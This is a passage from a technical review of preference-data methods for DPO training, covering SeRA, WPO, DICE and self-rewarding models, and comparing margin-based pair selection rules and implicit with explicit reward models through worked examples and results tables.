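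Results also depend on how the answers are labelled. Yu and colleagues ran two more experiments in which Qwen3-VL trained on its own answers, with 32 samples per prompt. When they sorted the answers by outcome alone, the average score on three tests fell from 81.1 to 75.8. When a judge model scored each answer against a checklist written for that question, the average rose to 82.7. An answer can reach the right result through faulty reasoning, and pairs based only on the outcome reward that. With the same model and the same source of answers, the two ways of choosing pairs gave averages 6.9 points apart, which is more than EuroLLM lost in any language from the swap to aya-3B's answers.

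The strength of the model relative to the dataset explains much of the remaining difference in results. Llama, which already wrote better answers than UltraFeedback's, gained more from its own answers, while Phi-2 and the untrained Zephyr, which wrote worse ones, gained more from the dataset. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and most current models write better answers than the ones in it, so a comparison that favoured it for Zephyr is weak evidence of how well it would work for them. Their developers could still use pairs from other models, as many makers of released models do, but would need to check that the preferred answer is better than the rejected one in a way their own model has not yet learned.

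## Trials of methods that let the model review its own data

Checking an old dataset against the current model normally requires a judge, which costs money. Several methods use the policy itself instead. A policy trained with DPO gives an implicit reward for any answer, so a developer can use it to rank old pairs and label new ones without further human judgements. SeRA (Self-Reviewing and Alignment) does both. Ko and colleagues designed it for datasets whose answers and labels date from before training.

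### How SeRA works

SeRA begins with an ordinary round of DPO on the whole dataset, because every margin is zero until the policy differs from the SFT model. Each later round has four steps.

1. Compute the implicit reward margin of every pair in the original dataset, and keep the pairs with the largest margins.
2. Sample several new answers to each prompt from the current policy, and compute the implicit reward of each.
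3. For each prompt, pair the highest-scoring new answer with the lowest-scoring one, and keep the new pairs with the largest margins.
4. Make the current policy the reference model, and train on the old and new pairs together.

The margin is $\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$, the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, without multiplication by β.

Suppose a dataset has four pairs, and each round uses three old pairs and one new one. After the first round, the old pairs have these log-ratios:

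| Old pair | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Margin | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −4 | 7 | yes |
| 2 | −2 | −14 | 12 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | −3 | no |

Pair 2 has the largest margin even though its winner became less likely, because its loser's probability fell much further. Pair 4 has a negative margin, which means the policy's implicit reward is higher for the loser than for the winner even after training on that pair.

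The policy now writes three new answers to the prompt of pair 4:

| New answer | Log-probability under the policy | Log-probability under the SFT model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| B | −61 | −62 | 1 |
| C | −52 | −50 | −2 |

SeRA makes A the winner and C the loser, with a margin of 8, and discards B. If the best new pairs for the other three prompts have margins of 6, 5 and 3, SeRA adds only "A beats C" to the training set. Nobody has judged A or C, so the label depends on the assumption that if DPO has made one answer more likely and another less likely, the first is better.

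Updating the reference model is essential to this scheme. If the SFT model remained the reference, pair 2 would have a gradient weight of only 0.08 at β = 0.2, the value used for the smallest model in the experiments. SeRA would have selected the pairs with the least effect on training. The update returns every weight to one half, so these pairs regain their full effect.

Labelling its own data can lock a policy into its mistakes. If the first round leaves it with a slight taste for bullet points, it will label bulleted answers as winners, and the next round will strengthen the taste. To limit this, SeRA averages the implicit reward over two rounds:

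$$r_t(x,y) = (1-\gamma) \log \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log \frac{\pi_{t-2}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-3}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the SFT model, $\pi_1$ is the policy after the first round, and so on. Ko and colleagues set γ to 0.3, which gives the latest change 70% of the weight. The formula needs three earlier models, so it first applies when SeRA selects data for the third round.

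In the example, suppose that the margin of pair 1 grows by 2 during the second round and that of pair 4 grows by 3. Pair 4 wasn't in the training set, but its probabilities can still change because the model uses the same parameters for all answers. Pair 4 would rank above pair 1 if only the latest round counted. With averaging, pair 1 scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 3.5 and pair 4 scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−3) = 1.2, so pair 1 stays ahead.

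The averaging made little difference. With γ at 0.3, about 97% of the selected pairs were the same as without averaging. Win rates were higher with γ between 0.1 and 0.5 than with 0.7 or 0.9, but they were all within about 3 points of each other. Averaging also can't remove an error that both rounds share.

Ko and colleagues favour keeping pairs with large margins because DPO treats every label as certain, even though judges would be nearly evenly split on some pairs. They prove that a policy's error in ranking answers is limited partly by how far its estimated preference probabilities are from the true ones, and argue that training on clear-cut pairs keeps this gap small. The proof assumes that the training pairs are a random sample, which a selected set is not, so it supports the intuition without showing that selection helps. Researchers disagree about whether the pairs with the largest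 margins are the right ones to keep.

### Results on three models

Ko and colleagues tested SeRA on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Pythia 2.8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 or early 2024. Each model first went through SFT on chatbot conversations. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, and training lasted three rounds of one pass each. In the later rounds, SeRA kept 70% of the old pairs and added new pairs equal to 30% of the dataset, so it used as many pairs per round as the other methods. The policy generated four answers to each prompt.

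The table shows how often each trained model beat its own SFT model on AlpacaEval's prompts, with Claude 3 as the judge and ties counted as half a win. In the last row, SeRA added twice as many new pairs as there were in the dataset.

| Training | TinyLlama | Pythia | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1 | 53.0 | 71.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 64.5 | 63.2 | 89.0 |
| SeRA, equal data | 74.2 | 70.7 | 86.9 |
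| SeRA, more new pairs | 70.0 | 77.4 | 92.7 |

Iterative DPO in this table appears to mean training repeatedly on the original pairs while updating the reference model, without new answers. On TinyLlama and Pythia, it improved on DPO by roughly half as much as SeRA did, so a large part of SeRA's improvement may come from the extra rounds and the updated reference model.

On Mistral, the strongest of the three, SeRA had no advantage over iterative DPO at equal data. Each led on two of the four sets of test prompts, and the average win rate was 86.5% for SeRA and 86.7% for iterative DPO. SeRA took the lead only when it had 2.7 times as many pairs in each later round, with no comparable increase for iterative DPO. The DPO figure for Mistral is also a weak baseline because it comes from Zephyr, a publicly released model that other researchers had trained.

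Adding more new pairs lowered TinyLlama's win rate on AlpacaEval. On UltraFeedback's own test prompts, it raised the win rate until the new pairs reached twice the size of the dataset, but the rate dropped slightly at three times. Ko and colleagues suspect bias in the policy's labels or too little variety among its answers. When the total number of pairs was fixed, mixtures with 30% to 70% new pairs did better than old or new pairs alone.

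SeRA also works with other losses, but how much it helps varies. On TinyLlama, it raised iterative IPO's AlpacaEval win rate from 56.5% to 69.3%, but iterative SLiC-HF's only from 70.6% to 70.8%. Gains shrank in later rounds, with TinyLlama's win rate on UltraFeedback's test prompts rising from 70.2% after the second round to 73.1% after the third and 74.8% after the fifth.

Reviewing the data takes little compute because an implicit reward requires only the answer's probability under two models, with no text generation. On TinyLlama, training took 3.27 hours, and selecting old pairs, generating answers and scoring them added 1.18 hours, or 36%.

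It is less clear that SeRA removes pairs because they are stale. When different models reviewed the same dataset, the sets of old pairs they kept overlapped by about 90%, compared with 70% expected from random selection. TinyLlama and Mistral differ a lot in ability, so their selections should have differed more if the margin mainly measured how far a pair was from a particular policy's writing. The margin seems to reflect something about the pair itself, such as how clearly one answer beats the other. However, the three models had similar SFT, which may explain some of the agreement.

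### Reversed labels, human preferences and length

Selection should help most when some labels are wrong. To test this, Ko and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a random 20% or 40% of the UltraFeedback pairs and trained TinyLlama on the result. They also tested rDPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels. The table again gives win rates over the SFT model on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
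|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.1 | 50.2 | 48.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 64.5 | 57.0 | 47.8 |
| rDPO | – | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| IPO | 54.1 | 67.6 | 57.9 |
| SeRA | 74.2 | 71.2 | 66.1 |

SeRA lost 8 points when 40% of the labels were reversed, while iterative DPO lost 17 and ended below the SFT model. SeRA probably lost less because randomly reversed labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. A policy that has learned the pattern gives those pairs small or negative margins, like pair 4 in the example, and SeRA drops them. A consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, would be part of the pattern, so it would not produce low margins.

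IPO did 13 points better with 20% of the labels reversed than with the original labels. Either its settings differed or single runs vary widely, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable. At each noise level, SeRA also did worse than IPO in one of the other comparisons.

Two more tests on TinyLlama used the human preference datasets HH-RLHF and TL;DR (Reddit summaries). They added an online method, in which a reward model based on Mistral 7B evaluated the policy's new answers.

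| Training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.0 | 59.6 |
| Online feedback from a reward model | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| SeRA, selected old pairs only | 65.4 | 61.0 |
| SeRA | 66.1 | 62.7 |

On HH-RLHF, selecting old pairs accounted for most of SeRA's lead over iterative DPO, and new answers added less than a point. On summaries, selection and new answers each contributed about half of the lead. SeRA used no separate judge and still did better than the online method, but by only 1.5 and 3.2 points, and the reward model wasn't trained specifically for either dataset.

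Ko and colleagues also tested whether selection stops the policy from favouring answers for their length. They measured how much of the variation in the winners' implicit rewards a linear fit on answer length could explain. The share was 13% after training on all the pairs and 8% after SeRA's selection. Selecting pairs by the difference in their GPT-4 scores raised it to 16%, and selecting by log-probability under the reference model raised it to 57%. GPT-4's quality scores explained 8% of the variation both with SeRA's selection and with no selection.

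Training on fewer pairs also means fewer updates, which might explain part of the change. When SeRA kept only 60% of the pairs, the share explained by length fell to 5%, but the share explained by GPT-4's scores also fell, to 7%. Ko and colleagues think a policy first learns the clear differences between answers and later learns spurious ones such as length. If so, stopping training earlier could have a similar effect.

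### Weighting old pairs by how likely they are

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) keeps every old pair but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce. SeRA's selection doesn't consider whether the policy would still write the answers in a pair.

The reasoning behind WPO starts from an impractical procedure that samples pairs of answers from the current policy without end and discards every pair that isn't in the labelled dataset. The remaining pairs would be on-policy, and each would appear in proportion to the product of its two answers' probabilities. Multiplying each pair's DPO loss by that product has the same effect without any sampling. WPO recalculates the weights at every update and treats them as constants when computing the gradient, so the policy can't lower the loss just by making both answers unlikely.

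Zhou and colleagues weight each pair using the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each answer, because the raw probabilities of long answers are too small and too varied to use. Suppose all answers have 60 tokens, and the policy gives the two answers in one pair log-probabilities of −42 and −50, and those in an older pair −90 and −150. The weights are 0.50 × 0.43 = 0.22 for the first pair and 0.22 × 0.08 = 0.02 for the second, so the first counts about 12 times as much. With raw probabilities, it would count about 10⁶⁴ times as much.

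A second adjustment deals with prompts that have many reasonable answers. If 100 words could equally well come next, even a word chosen by the policy has a probability of only 1%. WPO divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point:

$$w = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t(y_t)}{\sum_v p_t(v)^2} \right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, $p_t$ is the policy's probability distribution over tokens at that position, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the policy is choosing among 100 equally likely tokens, the numerator and denominator are both 0.01, so the token's contribution is 1. Answers sampled from the policy therefore get weights close to 1, and less typical answers get lower weights.

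WPO can reduce the weight of a pair that SeRA ranks highly. In the earlier example, SeRA ranked pair 2 highest because the policy had become about a million times less likely to write the losing response. The same drop would reduce the pair's weight in WPO, but only by about a fifth if that response has 60 tokens, because WPO averages over tokens.

WPO's weight doesn't account for how likely each answer was under the model that wrote it (the source model). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which reweights old pairs to train a reward model, divides an answer's probability under the current policy by its probability under the source model. Without that division, answers that were common from the source model stay over-represented. If the source model gave one kind of answer four times as often as another, and the current policy gives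 both equally often, WPO weights them equally. The first kind then still makes up most of the training. Developers can't compute this ratio for UltraFeedback because they don't have GPT-4's probabilities.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models, first on UltraFeedback and then on a mixed dataset. For the mixed dataset, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The DPO and WPO figures are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points.

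| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO on UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO on mixed data | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO on mixed data | 42.0 | 45.8 |

The weights added about 4 points for Mistral and 6 for Llama on UltraFeedback. They require almost no extra computation because DPO already computes the probabilities they use. Without the adjustment for prompts with many reasonable answers, Mistral scored 22.0. The weights also raised IPO's score on Mistral from 25.0 to 29.4.

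Changing the data made a much bigger difference, adding 16 to 17 points under plain DPO. Some of that gain may come from the mixed data's similarity to the benchmark, since GPT-4 Turbo helped write and label the data and also supplied AlpacaEval's reference answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that weighting old pairs doesn't work as well as training on the policy's own answers.

Another WPO experiment weighted each pair by only one of its answers. Weighting by the losing answer's probability alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the winning answer's alone usually did worse than unweighted DPO. This fits the squeezing effect, since down-weighting pairs with unlikely losing answers avoids some of it. If a developer can generate only one new answer per pair, it is probably better to replace the losing one.

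### Labelling new answers with the implicit reward

WPO adds nothing to the dataset, so it can't correct mistakes that appear only in the policy's own answers. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO to label new answers. Their method, DICE, is close to the second half of SeRA. In each round, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a pair, and the current policy becomes the next reference model.

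DICE differs from SeRA in how it handles length and old pairs. Before correction, the winners chosen using the implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. DICE subtracts a penalty for each character and searches for the penalty that brings the average difference closest to zero. Chen and colleagues reduced this difference to −21 characters. The search only re-ranks existing answers, so it requires no trial training runs.

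DICE also mixes in old pairs, a technique called experience replay, to keep the policy from drifting as it trains on its own labels. It picks the old pairs at random, whereas SeRA ranks them by margin. A half-and-half mixture worked best for Zephyr, a result similar to SeRA's.

In the main experiment, each round had 300 updates on 9,600 pairs. One comparison repeated DPO on about 10,000 of the pairs from the models' original training, and in another the policy scored its new answers in writing. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one and two rounds.

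| Training | Zephyr 7B, round 1 | Zephyr 7B, round 2 | Llama 3 8B, round 1 | Llama 3 8B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, original reference model | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Old pairs, updated reference model | 13.4 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| New answers, written scores | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Before these rounds, Zephyr scored 12.7 and Llama 18.2. A second round of training on old pairs lowered Zephyr's score to well below where it started, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to stale data and overfitting. The same training didn't hurt Llama, so repeated training on old pairs isn't always harmful.

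Much of the gain came from the length penalty. Using only new pairs, Zephyr scored 13.3 after one round without the penalty and 18.9 with it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 to 876 characters and lowered the score to 14.4. SeRA has no such penalty and relies on selection to limit the effect of length.

DICE's gain on Zephyr looks less impressive beside the WPO results. The public Zephyr model was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT model that Zhou and colleagues used for Mistral. Their plain DPO runs on that data scored 20.6, about the same as Zephyr after two extra rounds of DICE. Sun and colleagues got 20.8 from one round of DPO on UltraFeedback. Small differences in testing could affect the comparison, but better settings for the original DPO run might have improved Zephyr as much as the self-labelled data did.

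The pairs also helped with other losses, though less than with DPO. On Zephyr, they raised the score from 14.8 to 18.5 with IPO and from 13.5 to 15.9 with the hinge loss. Chen and colleagues saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds and warn that training can collapse if the first round of DPO leaves the policy with a poor implicit reward.

### Asking the model for a written verdict

A language model can also judge an answer by writing an evaluation of it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted the policy to award each answer up to five points, one each for qualities such as relevance, completeness and clarity. The policy wrote a short justification and then a score. Because the score varied between attempts, they averaged three attempts per answer.

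The trial started with Llama 2 70B and a small amount of human data. SFT used 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging answers, with scores that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each of several thousand new prompts, scored them, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. A second round repeated this with the improved model. DPO used no old preference pairs, so the method avoids stale answers rather than repairing an old dataset.

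| | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, not corrected for length | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judge improved along with the policy, although neither round of DPO included examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so it improves when the model follows instructions better. But answers more than doubled in length, which the researchers acknowledge may have contributed to the win rate. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little.

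An implicit reward measures only how preference training has changed a model, so it is zero for every answer before that training starts. It can't take account of a new criterion, such as a preference for shorter answers, without further training. A written verdict can use anything the model knows and can follow new criteria, but it depends on the prompt's wording. Yuan and colleagues' model, before any training in judging, agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with their prompt and 26.6% with another five-point prompt.

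Written scores are also coarse. If four answers all get four points, there is no pair to train on. Implicit rewards rarely cause this problem because two are almost never equal. Chen and colleagues think this coarseness is why written scores helped Llama so little, since its answers were mostly good and hard to tell apart on a six-step scale.

Small models may be unable to judge their own data. When Ko and colleagues gave TinyLlama the judging prompt, it returned meaningless text, and Mistral 7B once gave a score of 10 on a 5-point scale. On Mistral, judging with written scores took 54.6 hours, compared with 4.3 hours for implicit rewards. The resulting models scored 8.32 and 8.53 out of 10, respectively, on a set of 80 questions.

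These comparisons favour the implicit reward. Chen and colleagues tested the written method without the judging examples that had raised the agreement of Yuan and colleagues' model with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and both comparisons used models about a tenth the size of Llama 2 70B. Current models follow scoring instructions far more reliably, so the gap in quality may have narrowed or reversed. Generating a verdict still takes longer than computing two probabilities.

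Later work has tried to make self-judgement more reliable. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical solutions one step at a time, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports gains from making a model's internal ways of scoring answers agree with each other.

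*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theoretical account, but it defines the self-reward as an answer's log-probability under the current policy, rather than as a written verdict or DPO's implicit reward. Under this definition, the more likely of two answers always gets the higher reward, and training makes it more likely still. This helps only if the policy's most likely answers are also its best.

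## How far the model's own reward margin can be trusted

SeRA keeps the old pairs with the largest implicit reward margins. Other researchers compute much the same quantity but keep the pairs with the smallest margins, or those in the middle of the range, and also report good results from a fraction of the data. These methods compute the margin with different models and at different stages of training, so their rules don't necessarily contradict each other.

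### Which pairs to keep

Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, also treat small and negative margins as noise. They train a proxy model on the whole dataset and discard any pair whose margin is negative under the base model and even lower under the proxy. Elsewhere in the method, they define the margin as the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, with no reference model. If the filter uses the same definition, the change from base to proxy is the implicit reward margin before multiplication by β. For example, a pair that goes from −5 to −8 has an implicit margin of −3, and the filter removes it because its margin started negative and fell.

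Ru and colleagues also aim to drop some of the pairs whose margins stay small. Their published formula instead makes those pairs the most likely to be kept, so either the formula has a sign error or the experiments didn't do what the text describes. On models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the full method improved length-controlled win rates by 3.4% on average. The method also rearranges the training batches and adds a loss term that rewards larger margins, so this gain can't be attributed to the filter alone.

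Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, score each pair with models that were not trained on it. They split the dataset in half at random, train the SFT model with DPO on one half, and compute its DPO loss on every pair in the other. Then they swap the halves. They do this for three random splits, which produces six models and three scores per pair, and average each pair's scores. A high loss means a small or negative margin. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the pairs with the highest losses (half of UltraFeedback) and trains on the rest. It raised DPO's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 9–16%.

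They argue that the discarded pairs are too hard for the model rather than mislabelled. On a smaller and cleaner dataset, the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 81% for a 14-billion one. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, which they take as evidence against mislabelling. However, reversal helps only if most of those labels are wrong, so the test can't rule out a mixture of wrong labels and hard pairs. Questionable labels are common in popular datasets, where *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that the loser scored at least as high as the winner in 20–30% of pairs.

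In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They compute the margins before training, using a Llama 3 8B model already trained with iterative DPO, with its SFT version as the reference model. They then train a different model, Tülu 3 8B, on the selected pairs. The table shows Tülu 3 8B's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after DPO. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three datasets are synthetic.

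| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-margin 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

Selection improved results by about a point over a random tenth of the data. But when Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on the selected Skywork pairs, its accuracy on reasoning was 61%, compared with 84% after training on all the pairs.

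Their justification is that DPO's gradient weight is larger for a pair with a margin near zero than for one with a large positive margin. But that weight depends on the margin under the model being trained. Tülu starts training with every margin at zero, and so every weight at one half, whatever the Llama model's margins are. The argument therefore doesn't explain why pairs with small margins under another model should be useful.

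Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, keep the pairs with medium estimated influence, which is roughly how far one update on a pair would lower the loss on a separate validation set. They sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by influence and continued training on each group. Training on the low-influence group raised the loss on held-out pairs. Training on the high-influence group lowered it at first and later raised it, and only training on the middle group lowered it steadily.

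Estimating influence for those 5,000 pairs took 10 hours on a 1-billion-parameter model, so the researchers replaced it with two scores that together took five minutes to compute. One is the pair's implicit reward margin under the policy after one pass over the training pairs. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under that policy and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The researchers keep a pair only if both scores fall in the middle of their ranges, then retrain the policy.

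When trained on the 64% of pairs selected with its own reward margin, Llama 3.1 8B beat its SFT version in 87.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts. The win rate was 78.4% with all the pairs, 75.9% with a random 64%, and 83.8% with pairs selected with an outside reward model. Training only on the discarded pairs still gave 61.2%, so they had some value.

### Whether the rules measure the same thing

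The five methods differ in which model computes the margin and whether that model has already trained on the pairs.

| Method | Model that computes the margin | Trained on the scored pairs? | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeRA | The policy, before each later round | Yes | Largest 70% |
| Ru and colleagues | A proxy, compared with the base model | Yes | Most, without negative margins that fall |
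| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on the other half of the data | No | Largest half of UltraFeedback |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | The policy, after one pass | Yes | Middle of the range |
| Qi and colleagues | A different model, already aligned | Not as part of the method | Smallest 10% |

A model's margin on a pair can depend on whether the model has trained on that pair. If the pair has the wrong label, a model that has trained on it may have memorised the label and give the pair a positive margin, while a model that hasn't will probably give it a negative one. Selective DPO would discard the pair if its margin were negative. Qi and colleagues' rule would keep it, because they rank margins by signed value, with negative margins first.

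Even an ideal model would give some pairs small margins, for different reasons. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the β-scaled margin that minimises the expected DPO loss on a pair, which is the log-odds that a label favours the winner:

$$\beta m^* = \log \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that a label favours the winner. If 90% of labellers would choose the winner, the ideal scaled margin is 2.2, and if 60% would, it is 0.4. If someone reverses a fifth of all labels at random, the 90% becomes 74% and the ideal margin drops to 1.0. A small margin can therefore mean that the answers are about equally good, that the labels are noisy, or that the model hasn't yet learned the difference. A developer who wants to keep the pairs the model can still learn from can't identify them from the margin alone.

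Qi and colleagues compared their rule with Selective DPO, which did no better than random selection on SHP and worse than random on the other three datasets. But they kept only 10% of the pairs, whereas Gao and colleagues kept half of UltraFeedback, and a model may learn very little from the easiest tenth of a dataset. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as using a reward model's uncertainty, which isn't part of Gao and colleagues' published procedure, so it's unclear what they tested.

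The results suggest discarding pairs that a model ranks wrongly when it hasn't trained on them, and keeping more than just the easiest of the rest. The small-margin rule doesn't fit this pattern, but it beat random selection only slightly.

The studies disagree less than they seem to about whether a pair's value depends on the model. Gao and colleagues found that four models learned to rank 300 test pairs correctly in much the same order, even when they had trained on different data. SeRA's selections also overlapped heavily between models. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models from different families selected noticeably different pairs. Models could roughly agree on which pairs are hard and still differ on the cutoff for selecting them. A rule that keeps the middle of the range has two cutoffs, which leaves more room for selections to differ.

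### Implicit rewards as judges

All these methods assume that the implicit reward carries some information about quality. To test this, researchers measure how often the implicit reward ranks unseen pairs correctly, and compare its accuracy with that of an explicit reward model, which has a separate scoring layer and trains on the same pairs.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit and explicit rewards using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of runs. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of runs, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

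One of their tests resembles what happens as training data age. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from Llama 3 8B models, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs. The explicit reward model was again more accurate. A policy that labels its own new answers also faces familiar prompts with unfamiliar answers.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap between explicit and implicit reward models to how each reward depends on an answer's wording. An explicit reward model scores the vector that represents the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so training that raises the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of individual tokens. For example, if a winning answer begins with "Certainly", training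 makes that token more likely and can make "Sure" less likely in the same position. An equally good answer that begins with "Sure" may then receive a lower reward.

They proved an extreme case of this for one-token answers, assuming that training doesn't change the vectors. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50%, while an explicit reward model can generalise if the vectors are well organised.

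An experiment without that assumption gave a more extreme result. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to rank agreement higher. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models remained perfect, but training had reversed the implicit rewards' ranking, which was right only 2% of the time.

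The effect was smaller on ordinary datasets. The table shows average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
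| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one when only the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed too. Razin and colleagues do not explain its 10-point lead on mathematics and code. The 10-point gap they found on unseen UltraFeedback pairs also conflicts with the near tie that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. Training settings may explain the conflict, since Lin and colleagues gave the implicit reward two passes over the data and the explicit one a single pass.

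Another possible explanation is that a model used as an implicit reward has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, although its model never wrote a correct route. The test measured only how accurately the rewards ranked answers, so the fact that judging is easier than writing could still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

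Two studies from 2026 also favour explicit reward models. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test from prompts that each call for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The Tülu 3 project's reward model picked the suitable answer in 62.7% of pairs, while its DPO model, used as an implicit reward, did so in 55.4%. With four answers to choose from, the reward model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%, against 25% for guessing. The test measures sensitivity to instructions about style, which is only part of what a judge of preference data needs.

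The other study, Zhang, Zhou and Cai's work on preference distillation, tested how easily each kind of reward memorises labels. The researchers labelled the pairs in HH-RLHF at random, so there was no pattern to learn, and trained both kinds of reward from the same Pythia 1.4B model for three passes. The explicit model's loss stayed at the level of guessing, but DPO's loss fell almost to zero, so the policy had memorised the random labels. Its loss on correctly labelled held-out pairs rose.

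They attribute the difference partly to the output layers. The explicit model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. The comparison doesn't show that explicit reward models don't memorise labels, because the rest of the network is the same size in both models and could also memorise them. The comparison also used only one learning rate.

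### The circularity objection

The random-label test shows a weakness in any rule that computes margins on pairs the model has trained on. A loss near zero means almost every pair has a large positive margin. SeRA's rule would have flagged nothing in that dataset, even though every label was meaningless.

Such margins can still be useful after brief training. SeRA's first review comes after one pass rather than three, and it still helped when 40% of the labels were wrong. The margin should become less informative as training continues and the model memorises the wrong labels too.

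*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that explicit reward models memorise high-margin pairs more than low-margin ones, probably at the expense of robustness. It leaves DPO to future work. If DPO behaves the same way, repeatedly selecting the pairs with the largest margins would concentrate training on examples from which the model has little left to learn.

The objection is more serious when a model labels its own answers, because each round can strengthen the biases of the previous one. Researchers have proposed several remedies.

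SeRA's averaging over rounds barely changed which pairs it selected, so there is little evidence that the averaging helps. Gao and colleagues average over models trained on different random halves of the data, which reduces the influence of any one split. More importantly, no model scores pairs it was trained on, so memorised labels can't inflate the margins. The six training runs take as much compute as three passes over the full dataset. But all six models start from the same SFT model, so they may share its errors.

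Mixing in old labelled pairs keeps part of the training signal independent of the policy's own reward margin. SeRA did best with a mixture of old and new pairs, as did DICE on Zephyr. GPT-4 had labelled the old pairs in both, so the results support keeping outside labels, but not human labels in particular. They also don't show whether the old pairs helped by correcting errors in the new ones or just by adding variety.

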